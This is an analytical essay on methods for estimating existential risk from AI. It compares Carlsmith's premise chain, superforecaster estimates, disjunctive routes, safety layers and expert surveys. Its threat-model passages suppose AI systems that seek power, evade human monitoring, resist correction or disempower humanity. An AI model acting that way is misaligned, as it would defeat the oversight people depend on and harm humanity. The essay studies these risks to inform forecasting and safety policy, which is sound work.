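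In answers to supplementary questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4% chance (0.4 × 0.06). This is higher than 1%, but the deadline for the catastrophe is 130 years later, so both answers could be right if more than half of the risk falls after 2070. The 2.4% is also not a full estimate of the risk by 2200, because it leaves out catastrophes from AGI that arrives after 2070.

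The 40% for AGI is harder to reconcile with the 80% for APS systems by the same year. The two are compatible, because a system could meet Carlsmith's definition by excelling at a few important tasks, but Carlsmith wonders whether the difference in definitions justifies so large a gap. Superforecasters in another project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, seem to have expected slower progress. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, putting their forecasts into a model by Ajeya Cotra moves its median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. Carlsmith had cited the same model when he explained his 65%.

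### Which premises matter most

A product changes in proportion to each of its factors. Raising the superforecasters' figure for disempowerment from 5% to 10% would double their total, while raising their figure for incentives by the same five points, from 90% to 95%, would increase it by less than 6%. A reviewer with limited time should usually start with the smallest numbers in a chain, because an error of a few percentage points changes the total most there.

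By this measure, the disempowerment premise accounts for most of the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Their median for it was one-eighth of his figure, and substituting it alone lowers his total from 5.1% to 0.6%. Their medians for the first three premises were higher than his, and substituting all three would double his total to 10.3%. Substituting only the last three would reduce it to 0.1%. Judging by the medians, the superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that the world will face tempting but unsafe AI systems, but they expected people to cope much better.

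Whether 5% is reasonable depends on how likely humanity is to lose power over its future, given that AI systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage. Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion, by an estimate Carlsmith cites, and humanity kept that power. People who think AI failures would resemble such disasters will expect governments to contain them, while people who think the systems would learn from a failed attempt, hide and try again will see the damage as an early stage of a conflict that humanity may lose. More research on timelines or incentives wouldn't do much to resolve this disagreement.

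Carlsmith gives the last premise 95%, while the superforecasters' median is 40%. This gap differs from the others because Carlsmith regards the premise as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters about it. A modeller who defines permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe can drop the premise. Carlsmith's total then becomes 5.4%, and the product of the superforecasters' medians rises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

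One or two premises can produce far larger differences. The overall estimates in Carlsmith's collection of earlier reviews range from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to over 77%, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thorstad put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%. Replacing each of these with Carlsmith's 40% would raise Thorstad's total to 0.7%, about 32,000 times as high. Carlsmith's own total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises.

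### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think this method itself produces estimates that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the 2000s, calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters commit it when they split an event into many stages, give each a moderate-looking probability, and trust the tiny product. His example is Nate Silver's forecast that badly underestimated Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination.

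Part of the problem is that people don't condition properly on the earlier stages. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky, who suspects that Silver judged the later stages of the race using his existing view of Trump, when he should have asked what he would believe about Trump and the voters after seeing Trump win the earlier stages. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this rule find it hard to change their minds enough in response to hypothetical evidence.

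Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe takes three steps, and the world is equally likely to be fragile or robust. Each step has a 90% chance of happening in a fragile world and a 10% chance in a robust one. If we don't know which world we are in, each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, the world is probably fragile, so the second step now has an 82% chance. If that happens too, the third has an 89% chance. The correct total is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%, nearly three times as high.

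A critic could say the same about the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, then alignment has turned out to be hard and people have ignored or mishandled the warnings, which makes them more likely to mishandle the next stage too. The superforecasters may have taken this into account and still arrived at 5%, but we can't tell from the number alone.

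People are also reluctant to give a stage a very high probability. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* returns to Trump in late March 2016, when prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination. That is roughly equivalent to an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without a market price to cite, a forecaster who said 90% might have sounded overconfident, particularly to people who had read research on overconfidence.

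This reluctance causes larger errors in longer chains. If the correct probability for each of six steps is 95%, the event has a 74% chance, but a forecaster who never goes above 80% will estimate 26%. Splitting every step into two doesn't change the event's probability, but it lowers her estimate to 7%, and with enough steps almost any event would look improbable.

Carlsmith knew about this objection when he wrote the report, and he accepts that such biases are a danger. He replies that shorter arguments are also dangerous, because compressing a story into one or two premises can hide how many things must happen for it to come true. Some events do require many conditions, and a bias in one method of estimation doesn't show that another method is better. The chain rule is a theorem of probability, so a chain of any length gives the right answer if its conditional probabilities are right, and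 the objection is about whether people can supply those probabilities.

As a check, he restated the argument with three premises: people can build APS systems (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). These multiply to 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. He also reversed the premises, so that each described a way for things to go well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. These results are only weak evidence against the fallacy, because he was trying to keep his probabilities consistent across versions and, as he admits, was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would be to give each version to people who had not seen the other.

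The earlier reviews contain a clearer sign that the format matters. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who raised the multiple-stage objection himself, gave the premises 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. They multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Either he thought that 21 points of risk lay outside the premises, or he trusted his overall judgement more than his own chain. Soares, who also raised the objection, used three broader steps instead, at 85%, 95% and 95%, which come to about 77%. (Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, has a related complaint, that the report should have asked what it takes to reach safety instead of what it takes to reach disaster.)

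Good Judgment included a survey question to detect the problem. It described the multiple-stage fallacy to the superforecasters and asked whether the product of their six probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given the conclusion directly, and in which direction.

Asking for a direct estimate is sensible, but the answers need careful interpretation. The superforecasters had just worked through all six premises, so their direct estimates were no longer independent of the chain. They had also read in the question which way the bias was supposed to run. And a gap between the two numbers doesn't show which one is wrong. Someone whose direct estimate is higher may have failed to condition on the earlier premises when judging the later ones, or may have found the story of an AI takeover so vivid that she forgot how many steps it has.

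### How far Carlsmith moved

By October 2023 Carlsmith had moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their forecasts alone on questions about the distant future, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already allowed for the many thoughtful people who consider the risk lower than he does.

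The last of these reasons is sound up to a point, because evidence should move people less the more they expected it. As an invented example, suppose Carlsmith had started at 10%, thought it 80% likely that the superforecasters would come out lower than he did, and would have risen to 14% if their figures had been at or above his own. To be consistent, he must fall to 9% when they come out lower, because 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 9% = 10%. Carlsmith thinks he would in fact have expected lower figures from the superforecasters, and accepts that he has to come down at least a little if higher ones would have moved him up.

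His first reason is weaker, as he partly concedes. Good forecasters may succeed because of how they weigh familiar considerations, and very little of that skill would show up in a written review. If so, he should expect to find nothing new in the reviews whether or not the superforecasters are right. He also acknowledges that he discusses AI risk mostly with people who worry about it, which gives him a reason to take outsiders' numbers more seriously than their arguments alone would justify.

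## Models with several routes to disaster or several chances to avoid it

A chain of conditions gives the probability of a single route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's six premises, which multiply to about 5%, describe power-seeking AI and leave out deliberate misuse by people. Adding a premise about misuse wouldn't account for that risk, because multiplying by another probability can't raise the result. Estimating the total risk requires estimating each route separately and then combining the results.

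The omitted routes can be riskier than the one in the chain. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. He split the argument into five stages and put the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out in a reply that the blogger gave misuse a separate 8%. The two add up to a little over 10%, so quoting 2.6% as the blogger's p(doom) would leave out about three-quarters of the risk he sees.

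### Adding up the routes

Suppose a forecaster gives AI takeover a 5% chance by 2100, a fatal AI-designed pandemic 3%, and a permanent dictatorship propped up by AI 2%. Adding these gives 10%, but that counts any future containing two of the catastrophes twice. It is easier to work out the chance of escaping all three. If the routes are independent, that is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 90.3%, which leaves a 9.7% chance of at least one. In general:

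P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The correction is tiny here because the probabilities are small. If the routes had probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%, adding them would give an impossible 120%, while the formula would give 79%.

Routes to catastrophe are rarely independent. Some are mutually exclusive, and a modeller can make the others so by attributing each catastrophe to whichever route comes first. If three routes defined this way have probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%, their combined probability is exactly 10%.

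Other routes share a cause. Suppose that in one future out of ten, rival countries race to build AI without any safety rules, and that none of the three catastrophes can happen otherwise. In those futures takeover has a 50% chance, the pandemic 30% and the dictatorship 20%, so the overall figures are still 5%, 3% and 2%. If the routes are independent within those futures, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 7.2%. This total is lower than before because the catastrophes tend to occur in the same futures. However the routes are related, the total must lie between 5%, the probability of the most likely route, and 10%, the sum of all three. A forecaster who can't judge how they are related can at least report that range.

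Keeping the routes separate is useful even after calculating a total, because a measure against one may worsen another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a trade-off between controlling AI and distributing it widely. Allowing only governments and trusted companies to use the most powerful models makes misuse harder but concentrates power. If such a rule cut the pandemic risk from 3% to 1% and raised the risk of dictatorship from 2% to 5%, the total would rise from 9.7% to 10.7%, assuming the routes are independent.

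### The argument that catastrophe is the default

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares suspects Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy, a more basic problem than missing routes. A forecaster who gives every step about an even chance, to sound reasonably uncertain, will end up near 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three, whatever the event. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these two figures.

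Carlsmith tested his estimate by restating the premises as ways for things to go well, but Soares points out that this leaves the structure unchanged. Any one of the six going well is still enough for survival, so a forecaster who gives each an even chance will put survival at 98.4%. A real test would use an argument in which survival requires several successes. Soares supposes that survival requires all three of the following: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that handles alignment competently. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5% and the chance of catastrophe is 77.5%.

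*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which Soares published under his forum name (So8res, 2022), gives a longer list of things that must go right to avoid ruin. A leading organization must have a workable plan for using AI to make the world safe, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology to less careful developers. Soares thinks so many things have to go right that he puts the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, even without counting misuse.

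This argument can go wrong in the same way as a long chain towards catastrophe. Suppose survival needs ten successes, and there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent. Each success has a 95% chance if humanity is competent and a 40% chance if it isn't. The average chance of each success is 45.5%, and multiplying ten of those gives about 0.04%. But if humanity is competent, the chance of all ten successes is about 60%, so the overall chance of survival is about 6%. Soares accepts that survival is likelier than the product of the probabilities of his conditions, and that listing more problems can't push his estimate below the probability that he is wrong about human competence. But he thinks that probability is low, and cites the American government's early handling of Covid.

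Some of Soares's conditions aren't strictly necessary either. He says that very good technical solutions might make up for poor teamwork. A commenter on his post, titotal, objected that it never states a crucial premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If such an AI might fail, humanity has another chance to survive even after everything on the list has gone wrong. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor compared with what machines could achieve. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human study of Go after about three days of playing against itself. That result is much weaker evidence about a conflict in which the AI would need factories, money or human helpers than it is about Go.

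Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks people should ask how likely humanity is to reach a position in which nobody will ever deploy an AI system that disempowers it, much as players of a strategy board game often aim for a position from which they will probably win. He fears that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture one system or group of systems and forget that there may be many developers. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that disempowers humanity, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%.

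Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would require considering misuse, other disasters and merely mediocre outcomes, which his report was not meant to cover. He agreed that the narrower question of whether every developer will refrain is important.

Carlsmith's reply to Soares, printed alongside the *Comments*, is that some events do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. A good model should have as many separate conditions as the event does, and if one underlying factor drives several of them, that factor should be a premise itself. Carlsmith thinks his own chain meets this standard reasonably well, because almost any story of AI takeover includes great damage, a loss of human power and a permanent result. He doubts that routes outside his premises account for more than half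 of the risk from power-seeking AI.

Neither framing has a mathematical advantage, since the probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%. A forecaster can use this to find inconsistencies in her estimates. If her conditions for catastrophe multiply to 5% and her conditions for survival to 22.5%, she still has 72.5% to account for. Perhaps some of her conditions for survival are helpful but not necessary, or she has forgotten routes to catastrophe, or she has estimated the later steps without assuming that the earlier ones happened. She should keep revising until the two probabilities add up to 100%. The dispute between Carlsmith and Soares is largely about what would happen if people made no special effort. To support his position on that question, Soares needs evidence that powerful AI systems would be hostile or indifferent to us by default, which a list of things that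 must go right doesn't provide.

### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question through the ways humanity might survive. They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it, so that a catastrophe has to get through every slice. The four slices, or layers of safety, are:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
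- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- *Alignment*: AI becomes that powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
- *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable any powerful system that does have such goals.

They find reasons to doubt every layer. AI systems may help to build more capable ones, and millions of systems no smarter than people could still be dangerous if they ran the economy and the weapons. A ban would need worldwide agreement among competitors who each gain by continuing. An accident might lead to a ban, as Three Mile Island held back nuclear power in the United States, but the authors know of no accident whose lessons have shaped a technology for a thousand years.

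Cappelen and colleagues define alignment as requiring only that an AI system be indifferent to people, but an indifferent system might still compete with people for energy or resist their attempts to control it. If it flew off into space and left people alone, companies would build a more useful one to replace it.

Their main worry about oversight is that small risks accumulate. They ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, and even excellent oversight may not be good enough for that long. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years, but only 7% over seventy-five. Someone estimating the risk by 2100 should therefore have more faith in oversight than they do, even if she accepts all their criticisms of it. Their definition of destruction is also narrower than existential catastrophe, because it excludes cases in which AI rules politically but leaves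 people free in their personal lives.

The probability of destruction is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of the four layers has a 10% chance of failing, the result is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. With a 50% chance for each layer it is 6.25%, and with 90% it is 65.6%. The table shows these three cases and two mixed ones from the paper, listing each layer's chance of *succeeding* if the earlier ones fail.

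| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper contains two errors that anyone reusing its figures should correct. For a forecaster who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success, it puts the chance of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ = 0.316. The strong optimist considers destruction 6,561 times less likely than the pessimist does, but the paper mistakenly says the optimist considers survival 6,561 times likelier. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of about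 three.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus together at most an 80% chance still has at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total below 5%, she must then be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight. This shows how much optimism a low estimate requires, but not that 75% confidence is unreasonable, especially for someone forecasting over a shorter period.

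Although the paper is about survival, destruction in its model still requires four failures in a row. Soares thinks this structure makes estimates too low. The result therefore also depends on the choice of how many layers to distinguish.

Bentham's Bulldog's five-stage estimate shows how much the choice of stages can affect the result. He gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training aligns them, 70% that better methods succeed if it doesn't, 60% that a near miss leads people to shut the systems down, and 20% that the systems couldn't defeat us anyway. Multiplying the chances of failure gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%. If he had treated alignment as one stage and given it 70%, he would have got 8.6%. To get 2.6% with one alignment stage, he would have to give it 91%, the combined chance his two alignment estimates imply, but few people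 would think to say 91% if asked about alignment as a whole.

He says he avoided the multiple-stage fallacy by assuming at each stage that the earlier ones had failed, but Harms doubts that he adjusted his numbers enough. Harms also shows that multiplying probabilities over many stages can make the risk look high as well as low. The modest-sounding assumption that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years implies a 63% chance that it won't survive the century.

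### When one layer's failure weakens the next

A shared cause makes it less likely that at least one of several routes to disaster occurs, but more likely that every layer of protection fails. Suppose each of four layers, considered alone, has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. But a world that can't agree on a ban may also be bad at safety research, and an AI that competes with people for resources will probably try to evade their monitoring. If the chances of failure for the second, third and fourth layers rise to 70%, 80% and 90% once the earlier layers have failed, the chance that all four fail is 25.2%, about four times as high.

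Cappelen and colleagues allow for this by using conditional probabilities, as the chain rule requires. They compare the layers to a series of biased coins, where tails means that a layer has failed and humanity tosses the next coin only after tails. To estimate the probability that oversight works, a forecaster therefore has to imagine a world with no scientific barrier and no government ban, in which alignment has failed.

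A policy that strengthens one safety layer can also weaken another. In one hypothetical case, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Suppose a technical plateau has a 10% chance of preventing disaster, a ban 30%, alignment 50% and oversight 50%, which gives a total risk of 15.8%. If better safety devices raised the figure for oversight to 60% but lowered the figure for a ban to 10%, the risk would be 16.2%. A model-builder comparing policies should therefore estimate every layer again under each policy, not just the layer the policy is meant to improve. The example doesn't justify letting accidents happen, since they do harm of their own and might not lead to a ban.

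### When the order of events is uncertain

Both the chain and the layers represent whether certain events happen. In 2023 Froolow, who builds models in health economics, argued that analysts of AI risk had spent too much effort refining their numbers and too little questioning the structure of their models. Froolow used timing as an example. The usual model treats alignment as either solved in time or not, but researchers may solve it before or after dangerous AI arrives, and nobody knows which.

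Froolow kept most of Carlsmith's steps but turned them into a race between a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, and an unrelated catastrophe such as nuclear war. Froolow simulated the race thousands of times, drawing dates at random from a 2022 survey of people concerned about AI risk. In runs where alignment was solved first, AI could no longer get out of control. Adding the race lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%.

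The survey's median dates were around 2054–2057 for a catastrophe, if there was one, and 2060 for a solution to alignment. A model that used only these medians would always have the solution arrive too late. As a simplified example, suppose a catastrophe is equally likely to be due in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and a solution in 2050, 2060 or 2070. The median solution comes five years after the median catastrophe, but if the two dates are independent, the solution comes first in three of the nine equally likely pairs. A 9.8% risk would therefore fall to about 6.5%.

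That result depends on the two dates being independent. If rapid progress in AI brings both dates forward, the likely pairs might be 2045 with 2050, 2055 with 2060, and 2065 with 2070. The solution would then always come too late, and allowing for uncertainty about the dates would not lower the risk.

Froolow presents the numbers cautiously. The model assumes that alignment arrives all at once and removes the risk completely, although partial solutions seem more likely. Some of the survey questions were ambiguous. Part of the reduction also comes from futures in which another catastrophe, such as nuclear war, happens first, so the total danger to humanity falls by less than a third. The model is still useful because it can estimate the effects of delay, which a fixed chain can't. In one comparison, moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers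 had longer to work on alignment.

### Four probabilities and two routes

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, combine a short chain with two routes at its end. They begin with transformative AI, meaning AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and define four probabilities:

- *p₁*: transformative AI arrives within the chosen period.
- *p₂*: if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
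- *p₃*: if it takes over, its goals are misaligned from the start.
- *p₄*: if its goals are aligned at first, it can't be corrected when they later turn out to be wrong.

A takeover needn't be violent, since people might hand over decisions to keep up with competitors. The last probability allows for an AI that serves people well at first but then resists correction, perhaps after its actions have had side effects that nobody foresaw. Since its goals are either misaligned from the start or not, the two routes exclude each other and their probabilities add:

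p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%.

Growiec and Prettner then choose values for the four probabilities that roughly reproduce well-known people's estimates, including that of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is negligible. They stress that these values are their own illustrations, and that they know of no survey in which experts have given these probabilities.

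| Published estimate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 50% | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Bengio, 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Amodei, 10–25% | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Musk, 10–20% | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% |
| LeCun, under 0.01% | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

The close match is not evidence for the model, because four adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any single total. The published figures refer to different outcomes and deadlines, and some may include misuse, which the formula omits. The model also assumes that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over, and that a takeover by misaligned AI always leads to doom.

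The exercise is more useful for showing how people with similar totals might disagree about what to do. In the row for Bengio, guaranteeing either initial alignment or the ability to correct the AI later would reduce the risk from 19% to 12.5%. In the row for Amodei, guaranteeing initial alignment would reduce it from 20% to 15%, while guaranteeing later correction would reduce it to 9%. Growiec and Prettner themselves ask how much of this risk would be tolerable in return for faster economic growth.

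### Choosing a structure

A chain works well for estimating the probability of one well-defined route whose steps are all necessary, such as AI taking power against people's wishes by 2070. To estimate the total risk from AI, a modeller should build a separate chain for each route and then combine the results, with an explicit rule for catastrophes that have several causes. Engineers draw such combinations as fault trees.

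Layers are more convenient for deciding which safeguards to fund, because each layer corresponds to something people can strengthen. Estimating the effect of pausing or slowing AI development requires a model with dates, because a chain with a fixed deadline leaves out the extra research done during the delay. A short tree like Growiec and Prettner's is often enough to find out why two people disagree, as long as both supply their own probabilities.

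If the choice of structure isn't obvious, it helps to calculate the same outcome in two ways. If a forecaster gets 3% from a chain and 20% from a set of layers, using the same definitions and deadline, her two models contradict each other. Refining the individual numbers won't help until she finds the contradiction.

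## Getting the input probabilities from people, past cases and language models

After choosing a structure, a modeller can get the input probabilities by asking people, looking at similar past cases or, more recently, asking language models. Most of these sources give an estimate of the total risk, but a composite model needs the conditional probability of each part. The total can't be one of the factors in a chain, because it already includes the probability that people build advanced AI and the probability of every later step. It is more useful for checking the model's final result.

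### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey comes from the research group AI Impacts. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues the year before. Each participant got one of three questions about extinction. In the general one, they estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline or condition. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk, who reused the data, reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

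The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten respondents say 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%, close to the real results. The answers add up to 163, and the two highest contribute 120 of that. If the highest answer were 100% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 19.3% and the median would stay at 5%. Quoting only the median therefore hides the worried minority, while the mean alone makes their view look typical.

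AI Impacts asked researchers the questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. Across all three wordings, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%. Of these people, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

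The median of researchers' estimates doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points, so it would be misleading to report that their estimates had doubled. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until half the respondents say 10% or more, and then it jumps. In 2023 about 47% of respondents across the three wordings said 10% or more, by a calculation from the figures in the peer-reviewed version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). A shift of four or five people in a hundred was enough to double the median.

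The same jump explains an apparent inconsistency in the 2023 results. Another question asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That is one way the event in the general question could happen, so it can't be more probable, yet its median was 10%, twice that of the general question. The two groups of respondents differed very little. The share who answered at least 10% was 51% for loss of control and 47% for the general question, a difference that could be due to chance.

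The format of the question seems to matter more. All participants also had to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, below the 16.2% from the general question, although one would expect it to be higher because respondents were told to assume that the powerful machines exist. Some of them may have counted disempowerment as only "bad". Dividing 100% among five outcomes may also have made people think about the alternatives, while a question about one disaster did not.

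Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking about extinction in these terms itself promotes the idea. When a separate study, cited by Portfolio, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't show that researchers would give lower probabilities if the question were put more neutrally, because someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here.

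### Who answers, and what they can tell a modeller

The sample can change the answer much more than the wording does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event on the subject, with a question adapted from the general one. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The question differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the mean was probably higher mainly because people who worry about AI are more likely to come to such an event.

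Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, and their mean answer was 18.3%. If the rest would have averaged 5%, the mean for everyone invited would have been 0.1 × 18.3 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.3%. If they would have averaged 25%, it would have been 24.3%. There is no particular reason to expect either, but the size of the sample doesn't rule them out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like this may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

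The survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. Some of them are very worried. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that its interviewees aren't representative either, because it found them through its own contacts and many work on safety.

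Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers' knowledge of the technology doesn't make them good at forecasting how governments or markets will respond to it. Their answers should carry more weight for the technical parts of a model, some of which the survey covers. It asked respondents how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. A modeller could use that as a rough starting point for a premise about power-seeking, although the question didn't ask respondents to assume that the model's earlier premises were true.

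Timelines are the most obvious input to take from the survey, but they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For all *occupations*, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. In the 2024 round the dates were 2042 and 2098. Someone who needs the probability of such AI by 2070 can therefore get a figure above or below 50% from the same survey, so it is worth trying both to see how much the total changes.

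Another way to get usable inputs is to ask experts about several levels of harm instead of one extreme outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to spread their probability for each risk over several levels of severity, described in terms of injuries, damaged infrastructure and financial loss. They did this for two scenarios, one of which assumed that organizations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A modeller comparing safeguards needs estimates like these, which are conditional on a policy. But the forecasts cover only five years and concern catastrophes, so she would still have to estimate the probability that a catastrophe leads to extinction.

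### Why the experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

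Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the results section that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

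The evidence for this explanation is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation may also run the other way, with worried people reading more about AI safety. Field had participants read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or other technology, and it had no clear effect on their views. One short passage can't teach people much, but it would probably have shifted their views somewhat if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism.

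The survey also doesn't provide probabilities. Two people can both "strongly agree" that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks when one thinks the chance is 1% and the other thinks it is 50%. The survey is more useful for finding which variables people disagree about. Of Field's respondents, 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% thought future systems would be tools without goals, and 35% thought we could always turn them off. These are doubts about capability, alignment and control, and a modeller could ask each group for probabilities on the variable it doubts.

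### Forecasting tournaments

If AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, an alternative is to ask people who are good at forecasting. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity gave probabilities for the same questions. They first forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and could revise their answers. The organizers hoped this would bring the two groups' estimates closer together, but large differences remained.

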